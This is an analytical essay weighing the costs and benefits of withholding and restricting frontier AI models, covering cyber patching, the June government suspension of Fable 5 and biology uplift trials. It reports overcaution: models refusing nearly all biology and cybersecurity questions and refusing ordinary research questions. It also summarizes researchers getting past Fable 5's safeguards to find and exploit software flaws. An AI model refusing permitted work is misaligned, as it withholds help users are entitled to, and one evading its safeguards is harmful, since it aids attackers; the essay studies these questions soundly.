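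So the rise doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile, but it is better evidence about marginal risk. Attackers did a great deal of damage with models that nobody had withheld, which supports Uren's argument that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models. Releasing Mythos Preview in April could still have been dangerous, because attackers who connected it to something like Artex would have had a more skilful model and more unpatched software to attack.

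Incident records could narrow this down if investigators noted the date of each major breach, the model used and the weakness that let the attacker in. If 190 of 200 breaches came through stolen passwords and bad configurations, only the other ten would bear on whether the delay gave defenders enough time to repair software. The FBI has evidently examined some of the attackers' systems, so part of this information already exists. Anthropic could also check whether any flaw used in those ten breaches was already in its ledger, and the hash would prove when it had recorded the details.

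Anthropic's partners have the rest of the evidence, namely when they released each patch and how quickly users installed it. With that data, researchers could compare attacks on the partners' products with attacks on similar products from companies that never had access to the model, though Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random.

A more direct experiment is already possible for open-source software. Testers could give GLM-5.3 the versions in use on 7 April and count how many of the flaws that maintainers patched by 28 August it can find and exploit without hints. They would have to exclude any flaws whose patches the model might have seen in training. If it built working exploits for dozens of the flaws, the delay removed openings that attackers could have used from September, at least for people who had installed the patches. If it found almost none, those patches would do little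 to justify withholding Mythos Preview.

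## What withholding costs, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Repairs made during a delay count in favour of withholding a model, but the expected-value test also needs a figure for what people lost. These are the main costs to estimate:

| Cost | How to measure it | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's lost revenue and market position | Compare sales and forecasts from just before and just after the decision | Other events affect sales too, and some of the money goes to rivals |
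| Benefits that users go without | Give the withheld model and the best alternative the same ordinary tasks | Tests omit uses that nobody has thought of yet |
| Flaws left unrepaired by defenders without access | Compare repair times at similar projects with and without access | Developers tend to admit the most important projects first |
| Claims that outsiders can't test | Count how many of the developer's main claims someone independent has repeated | A count treats minor and major claims alike |
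| Power gained by those with access | Track partners' market share and the developer's own use of the model | Companies with access were often the strongest already |

### What the delay cost Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what his company had lost by withholding models. Nathan Calvin, who leads strategy at Encode AI, an advocacy group, had attacked Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked AI safety bill the company had drafted, and Amodei was answering him. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. One was holding back models of the Mythos class, which Anthropic had in February but did not make generally available until June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

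Calvin had a list of nine items too, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. It includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own. It also includes the leaked bill, which would override parts of state law. Amodei called the deals and the research ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

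None of Calvin's items concerns the Mythos delay. He was criticising the company's overall conduct, and Amodei offered the delay as evidence of good faith. The expense of the delay suggests that Anthropic meant its warning, but it doesn't make the delay more justified, because a more expensive delay has to prevent more misuse to be worthwhile.

Two of Calvin's items do affect how much a developer gives up by withholding a model. He noted that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, and that a second, weaker safety framework has no binding rules on models used inside the company. Withholding a model from customers doesn't stop the developer's staff from using it. Anthropic's engineers had Mythos Preview from February, so the company may have recovered some of its lost lead by building its next models faster.

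Amodei's count of four months is also generous, since it includes time Anthropic would have spent testing any new model. Only nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 on 9 June.

Sales figures can't show how much those weeks were worth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this disappointing for the company and suggested several causes, including unpopular Opus models, a strong new rival from OpenAI and customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps their data when they use Fable 5. Any of these could hide the effect of a delay that had ended in June.

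The government's suspension of Fable 5 fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. If losing the model cut sales by 5% for 18 days, Anthropic lost about $115 million in revenue. The 5% is a guess, but Anthropic could replace it with a real figure from its accounts.

Forecasts offer another way to estimate the loss. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares predictions made before and after the government's order. By its estimate, the suspension made a very bad year for Anthropic more likely but hardly changed the most likely outcome. The central forecast of the company's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The low end of the range for its stock market value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion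 once the government lifted the order.

These are one forecaster's judgements, and the method suits a surprise order better than a developer's own decision. On 7 April, for example, Anthropic revealed that it had a remarkable model and that it wouldn't sell it, so any change in forecasts that day would have reflected both pieces of news.

### What everyone else lost

A developer's lost revenue overstates the loss to society, because many of its customers will switch to another model. By the same logic as marginal risk, those customers lose only the difference between the withheld model and the next best one. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled without help from an older model. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. Customers who replaced Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 would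 have lost about 30% of their successes on such tasks, while those who switched to GPT-5.5 would have lost none.

Users also lose something when a developer releases a model with one capability blocked. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. On a test of graduate-level science, it scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to catch many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Experts could estimate this loss by reading a random sample of blocked requests and judging how many came from people doing legitimate work.

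Z.ai argues that small teams of defenders without access shouldn't have to depend on a few closed providers. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may never hear of a restricted-access programme, let alone qualify for it. With open weights, the volunteer needs suitable hardware but no invitation, and no company or government can switch the model off.

The June suspension strengthened the point about dependence, because it cut off Mythos 5 even for the defenders Anthropic had chosen. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck said that security leaders worldwide were now wary of relying on models that could disappear from the market. But publishing weights gives attackers the same tool on the same day, with safeguards they can remove. Z.ai's argument therefore supports widening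 restricted access more clearly than open weights, at least while important flaws remain unfixed. A developer could reserve places for small projects and publish how many applicants it turned away.

Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims, as critics of Mythos Preview had complained. Even when Fable 5 was on public sale, independent testers could only partly evaluate it because of its refusals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days, under a safeguard it had introduced to investigate misuse.

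The organisations with access gain power as well as protection. A security company that can use the best model may win customers from one that can't, and a government that sees models first learns of their capabilities before its rivals do. Anthropic is now drafting an industry standard for judging ways round a model's safeguards, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. These companies know the subject well, but the standard could also determine how easily their competitors can release models. In its own share prospectus, Anthropic warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Withholding a model may prevent strangers from misusing it but add to this concentration.

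### Why delay looks cheaper than it is

People who have never used a model don't know what they missed. A victim of AI-assisted fraud can complain to the police, but a small company breached in May through a flaw it would have found with Mythos Preview in April has no reason to connect the breach with Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. Reviewers who rely on complaints will therefore hear much more about harm from releases than about harm from delays.

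Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, have long argued that it is blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. When the agency approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, and there are lawsuits and hearings in Congress. If it delays a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year by six months, 500 people could die, but no family can know whether their relative was one of them. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious, even if they care equally about both kinds of death.

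The FDA's most famous success was holding up the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve it in 1960 and 1961. We know she was right because other countries sold the drug. Without that evidence, her refusal might have looked like needless obstruction. And if the drug had been safe, few Americans would have noticed what they lost by not having it.

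Patients who know what they are missing can change a regulator's incentives. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and over the next few years the agency introduced quicker routes for drugs that treat life-threatening diseases.

The comparison fits a government better than a developer, because a company loses sales when it withholds a model and so has a reason to release too early, while officials who stop a model lose no sales. More caution is also justified with models than with most medicines, because a patient can accept a new drug's risks in return for its benefits, but the target of a cyberattack has no such choice.

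Drug regulation also suggests a way to estimate the missing benefits. Once researchers know how much a drug helps, they can estimate what an earlier approval would have achieved. A reviewer could similarly measure how much Fable 5 helped its users after its release and estimate how much nine more weeks of access would have helped them. The reviewer would have to correct for the time people take to learn what a new model is good for.

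### The order of 12 June

The losses from the government's suspension of Fable 5 were much easier to see, because the model had already been on sale for three days. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote a script that sent it a greeting every minute, and recorded its last reply just before 10 pm Eastern time, just over four and a half hours after Anthropic received the order.

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Others questioned whether the law applied, since most people use AI models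 remotely and export rules don't cover remote access.

Anthropic had complained that the letter lacked specifics, but Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that it did mention a general fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate trigger was apparently a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also showed how to exploit a flaw.

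Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and the flaws were minor. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could produce the same demonstration. Despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch, no one had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic thought applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

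Officials blamed Anthropic's response to a flaw in its safeguards more than the flaw itself. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the flaw. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release, and that officials contacted the company on the Friday of the order. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had hours at most to fix the flaw.

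The Trump administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Two days after the June order, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted that "every passing day" proved his department right to have thrown Anthropic out, Fortune (2026) reported. This hostility is a reason to want evidence from someone other than the officials involved, though it doesn't make the security concern false.

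More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to around 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer:

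- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.
- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help to write a voluntary standard for the industry.

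### Later explanations, inquiries and lawsuits

On 18 June, while the models were still offline, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests supported the order, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. The government had given no official explanation by then, according to Duncan (2026) in the Washington Post.

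Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave the fullest public explanation in July. He told a House hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. He had been asked whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, which he would neither confirm nor deny. When asked whether his own bureau had analysed the model, he said this work belonged to CAISI, another part of the department. He also said that other agencies hadn't carried out a review and that the law didn't require one for this kind of letter.

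In August, five Democratic senators were still asking what legal authority and standards lay behind such restrictions. They called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it could push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Their letter suggests that the earlier questions had not been satisfactorily answered in public.

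No court appears to have ruled on the June order. Anthropic has sued over a separate decision, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Neither ruling establishes whether Fable 5 was dangerous. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

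Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus the government could impose similar restrictions again. Kessler had similarly told members at the hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate.

### Whether the return of Fable 5 vindicates the order

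Supporters of the order can say that it worked, since Anthropic fixed the safeguards and promised closer cooperation, while critics can say that it was unnecessary, since the same model was back within three weeks. The outcome fits both explanations. The government would have lifted the order if Anthropic had removed a real danger, but also if officials had overreacted and welcomed a modest fix as a way to back down.

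The fix itself is more informative. Anthropic says that small, older models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. If so, the technique added almost no risk, and blocking it prevented almost no harm. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when the order arrived. Both claims come from Anthropic, but CAISI could easily confirm or correct the second.

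The conditions were also a poor match for the stated fear. Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence, yet the government restored Fable 5 to users around the world. A better classifier makes the model less useful to foreign spies but doesn't stop them from opening accounts. Early access to future models is valuable to the government whether or not Fable 5 was dangerous. The order may therefore have given the government leverage without preventing any misuse.

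The case for suspending Mythos 5 is even weaker. Its safeguards were looser by design, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed nothing new about Mythos 5. Shutting it down took a defensive tool away from Anthropic's partners in the same week that Z.ai published GLM-5.2. The government might have had a separate reason, such as doubts about foreign partners, but it has not given one publicly.

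The best argument for the order is that on 12 June officials couldn't rule out that a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one, so a short pause to investigate could have been justified. That argument weakens with each day after testers could have given other models the same tasks and found that those models did just as well. The government could also have asked Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while the company trained the new classifier, which would have left Fable 5 available for most other work.

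By a rough calculation, if 100 million people each lost a benefit worth $1, the full suspension cost $100 million. To break even, it had to cut the chance of a $20 billion attack by half a percentage point. Suspending the model over a technique that only reproduced what weaker models could already do would reduce that chance by far less.

On the public evidence, the 18-day suspension was probably unjustified, even if a pause of a day or two was reasonable. Secret evidence could reverse that judgement, for example if intelligence agencies had caught a foreign service using Fable 5 for something other models couldn't do. Kessler says the government evaluated the risks before it acted. A dated copy of that evaluation would show whether officials had such evidence on 12 June or only Amazon's report, even if only members of Congress with security clearance could read it.

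## Biology, where there are almost no outcomes to observe

Reviewers of the cyber cases can argue over thousands of repaired flaws and reported breaches, but in biology there are almost no outcomes to review. Developers fear that a model could help someone make a weapon that kills on the scale of a pandemic, and there is no public evidence that anyone has made one with a model's help. A reviewer therefore has to rely on tests of what people can do with a model and on the harm the restrictions have done.

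### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose two experts disagree about a freely available model. The pessimist thinks it has raised the chance of a catastrophic biological attack to 1 in 1,000 a year. The sceptic thinks it has changed nothing and the chance is still 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who considers them equally likely to be right waits a year, and no attack happens. The probability that the pessimist is right falls from 50% to

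(0.999 × 0.5) / (0.999 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.5) ≈ 49.98%

Suppose an optimist puts the yearly chance of a biological attack after a model's release at 1 in 10,000, a pessimist puts it at 10 in 10,000, and an observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. After ten years without an attack, the observer's probability that the pessimist is right would fall only from 50% to 49.8%, and it would take about 1,200 such years to reach 25%. A single attack would raise it to 91%, but withholding is meant to prevent that attack. The disagreement still matters, because if an attack would kill 10 million people, the pessimist's estimate implies 9,000 more expected deaths a year than the optimist's.

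It is also hard to know whether anyone tried to make or use a biological weapon in a given year. Someone who tries to make one and fails has good reason to hide it, and even a successful attack can look like a natural outbreak. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials first blamed the people handling the food, and about a year passed before investigators established that the contamination was deliberate. State weapons programmes are hidden even better, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had saved one of them six months of work.

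### Data left out and results held back

Leaving viral sequences out of the training data made ESM3 and Evo 2 worse at virus-related tasks. The Evo 2 team found that the model's predictions about mutations in human viral proteins were little better than chance. The developers intended to remove this ability, but it could also help researchers working on vaccines and antiviral drugs.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 to test how well such a data exclusion still works after further training. In general, people with the weights and suitable data can restore at least part of the missing ability. A reviewer should therefore ask how much skill and money this takes. If any competent laboratory could do it in a week, the exclusion mainly stops amateurs, who are also least able to turn a design into a working virus.

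Scientists have withheld results as well as data, and biologists argued about this long before modern AI, notably over two bird flu papers. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina and colleagues used software for designing medicines to design toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They published the warning but not the molecules, and acknowledged that people would still know how to recreate the list if it were deleted. Withholding it probably prevented little harm, since a chemist with similar software could produce another, but other scientists also lost very little by not having it.

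Wittmann and colleagues had a stronger case for secrecy, because the problem they found could be fixed while it was kept secret. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In *Science* in 2025, the team reported that this software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A nonprofit now decides who may see the data and code, with stricter checks for the more sensitive parts.

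A reviewer can judge that decision without waiting for an attack by comparing the screening software's performance before and after the update, much like counting the patched flaws in Project Glasswing. The comparison is evidence that defenders used the delay, though a reviewer can't tell from it whether anyone would have ordered dangerous DNA in the meantime. Nobody had a similar repair to make while Urbina and colleagues kept their molecules private.

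### Models that stay on sale with biology blocked

AI companies have mostly chosen to release their models and block some answers. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under its rule of taking precautions when it can't rule out a danger. OpenAI did much the same in July when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. It treated the agent as highly capable in biology and added filters and monitoring, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

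Anthropic went much further with Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company improved the filters.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the filters, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. People can now ask Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result or help with clinical work. The filters still divert questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists therefore can't yet use the model for research. Life scientists who pass verification can use other Claude models, including Mythos, with looser safeguards.

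Anthropic's main reason for the block was that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". That is a claim about marginal risk, and the announcement includes no test results to support it. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in April, it measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. That comparison can show how much more dangerous AI has become since 2023, but not what Fable 5 added in June 2026, when anyone could download several capable open models.

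### What developers' trials have measured

Developers' own uplift trials have been small. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplifts of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic launched the same day without the stricter safeguards.

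Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these results contributed to the stricter safety level for Opus 4, and that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In groups that small, one or two able people can change the ratio considerably, so the trial alone was weak evidence for treating the two models differently.

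The system card for Mythos Preview describes three exercises with people, all using a version of the model that would not refuse:

- **Expert review.** More than a dozen specialists tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4.
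- **Protocol trial.** Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people using Opus 4.6.
- **Scenario trial.** Ten similar biologists planned a catastrophic biological attack. Graders did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

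Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, and even the best plan made with Mythos Preview had two. But the average is a poor guide to danger, because a plan with four fatal mistakes fails just as surely as one with seven. Models can improve on this measure for years without making an attack more likely to succeed, and then removing the last mistake could make a large difference. Anthropic acknowledges that carrying out even a perfect plan would be hard.

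The numbers are also noisy. People using Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, averaged only 5.6 critical failures, although they had four days to fit in their 16 hours and the later groups had three. The internet-only control group had just six people.

Anthropic concluded, with substantial uncertainty, that the catastrophic risk from new kinds of biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. It considered the risk from known weapons very low with its filters in place. So the biological evidence did not justify withholding the model, and Anthropic did not claim that it did. A company that had withheld the model on biological grounds would have needed to explain why filters were not enough.

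### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, ran a larger trial on computers. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and design tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

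Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, despite the models' safeguards. This is reason to doubt that ordinary refusals prevented much in 2025, and it supports Anthropic's decision to add separate filters. But Zhang and colleagues measured how well participants answered questions, and someone who can answer questions about a laboratory technique may still be unable to perform it.

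The best evidence on whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, and the virus they used is not known to cause disease. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

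Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The models helped with some of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use for another task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

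Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. From the combined results of all five tasks, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This fits the difference between the computer figure of 4.16 and the laboratory figure of 1.4. Suppose, very roughly, that these ratios applied directly to the sceptic's yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. The laboratory figure would raise it to 1.4 in 10,000, and the computer figure to about 4.2. With 10 million lives at stake, that is 400 or 3,200 extra expected deaths a year. Either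 toll would be terrible, but neither ratio is close to the tenfold increase that the pessimist assumed.

These ratios apply to novices using models from 2025. Trained biologists might gain more from a model in a laboratory, because they can spot its mistakes and already have the manual skills the novices lacked. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends starting to pilot trials with experts now and running new laboratory trials every six months. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

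### What the trials imply about May 2025

Participants in the Active Site trial could use Opus 4 without Anthropic's filters, so the trial comes close to testing the danger those filters were meant to reduce. It suggests the danger from novices was smaller than many people had feared. Anthropic could not have known this when it released Opus 4, because the trial began a month later and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

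Forecasters and experts surveyed beforehand expected a large effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The forecasters had some reason to worry. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

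So the May 2025 filters were a reasonable precaution given the evidence at the time, and most customers lost little because of them. The same evidence would have been a weak reason to keep the whole model off the market. Laboratory trials also take too long to guide a release. By the time this trial appeared, the companies had moved on to newer models. GovAI sensibly concludes that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

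### Releasing weights on measured marginal risk

In August 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2. Filters on a website would be useless once people had the weights, so OpenAI tested what an attacker might train the model to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training a private copy to be as capable as possible at biological tasks relevant to creating threats, and doing the same for hacking.

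OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered in deciding whether to publish the models' weights. The first was whether such training could bring the larger model up to "High", the level of danger at which OpenAI requires strong safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that it could not. The retrained model did worse than o3, which was also below that level. The second was whether publishing the weights would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues accepted that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and their results contributed to the decision to publish.

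This was a better basis for a decision than OpenAI had for GPT-2, because the company tested a deliberately dangerous version and compared it with the alternatives. The decision is also consistent with blocking biology in ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier, since that model was more capable. But the tests only covered the worst that OpenAI's own staff could make the model do in 2025, and somebody with better methods might get more out of the same weights in 2027. Because outsiders have the weights, they can repeat the tests, which they could not do if OpenAI had kept the model private.

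A newer release shows where this reasoning can lead. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI published Beam, its first open model, after comparing it with 12 other open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores on four written tests:

| Subject of the test | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 | Best other open model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
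| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% | 33% |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% | 14% |
| Practical virology | 52% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61% | 1st | 60.7% | 31% |

Reflection AI rated Beam's added risk as "Limited", which is fair on these figures. Beam scored highest on the most sensitive test, but its lead of 0.3 points on 100 questions is too small to matter. All 13 models beat the experts' score on that test, though the trials with novices are a reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger.

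The figures also illustrate the objection that the baseline keeps moving. If each of 12 releases raised the yearly risk by 5%, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the releases together would raise the risk by 80%. A reviewer can deal with this by making two comparisons. Comparing Beam with the other models from November 2026 gives the effect of Reflection AI's decision. Comparing it with models from a fixed earlier date gives the effect of the whole series, and Anthropic's 2023 baseline is useful for this.

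### Blocked attempts and refused biologists

Developers can also point to people they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, and biology is one of its seven subjects. McPhillips (2026) wrote in CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the report includes five biological case studies. Anthropic also found about 35 research efforts with potentially worrying activity in a 30-day period.

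The people in the case studies were working scientists. One wanted help with a grant application for research on how a virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic said that it could not tell whether any of them meant harm, and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that it chose to err on the side of caution. Some had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. That is suspicious, but a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable also has an innocent reason to hide.

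The count of 35 is therefore hard to use. At that rate, Anthropic would see about 420 such efforts a year. If 1 in 1,000 were a weapons project, the company would stop one every two or three years, and if 1 in 100,000 were, one about every 240 years. It would report the same number of blocked efforts either way.

Anthropic found no biological misuse of Fable or Mythos models. This is not evidence that the models are harmless, because Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question until three weeks before the period ended. It is also little evidence that the filters worked, because a blocked user could have switched to an older Claude model or another company's model.

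Biologists complain that the filters stop ordinary work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes a $4.59 comparison of several models, each asked to explain how a technique for analysing clinical samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four leading open models all answered, and a molecular biologist scored the two best open answers at 85% each and Opus 5's at 75%.

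One question and one grader can't establish which model is best at biology. But the test shows that refusing this question protected nobody, since anyone could get a good answer elsewhere for a few cents. For the same reason, the refusal did little more than annoy the researcher. Filters do the most good and the most harm when a closed model can do something that open models can't.

Anthropic's figures imply that at least 85% of the biology requests Fable 5 diverted at launch were harmless by the company's later standard, provided the August filters still stop everything dangerous that the earlier ones did. Allowing for the government's suspension, the stricter filters affected the public for about 40 days. That was a modest burden, worth imposing if Fable 5 offered dangerous help that was unavailable elsewhere, but not otherwise.

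Anthropic could test whether the block reduced risk by giving a random sample of the requests it blocked in those 40 days to an unfiltered copy of Fable 5 and to the best open models of June 2026. Experts in a secure setting could grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The block reduced a real marginal risk if Fable 5 was clearly more useful on the dangerous requests, but mostly inconvenienced biologists if the open models did about as well.

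## Who could review such a decision independently

Many of the tests that could settle these cases need something only the developer has, such as Anthropic's record of blocked biology requests or a copy of Mythos Preview as it was on 7 April. Anthropic could run the tests itself, but it would be judging its own decision. Outside reviewers help only if nobody with a stake in the verdict controls what they see or publish.

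### The parts of independence

A reviewer from another organisation isn't automatically independent. Someone else can still influence the verdict in at least five ways:

| Part | Independent arrangement | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Someone with no stake in the verdict chooses the reviewers, who serve a fixed term | A developer picks a friendly reviewer, or a government dismisses an awkward one |
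| Payment | The money comes from a third party | A reviewer softens its criticism to win the next contract |
| Access | A law or binding contract guarantees it | The developer narrows the scope or ends the arrangement |
| Publication | The reviewer decides, and removes only details that would help attackers | The developer deletes evidence that readers need to check the verdict |
| Power to compel | The reviewer can demand documents and testimony | The reviewer sees only what the developer volunteers |

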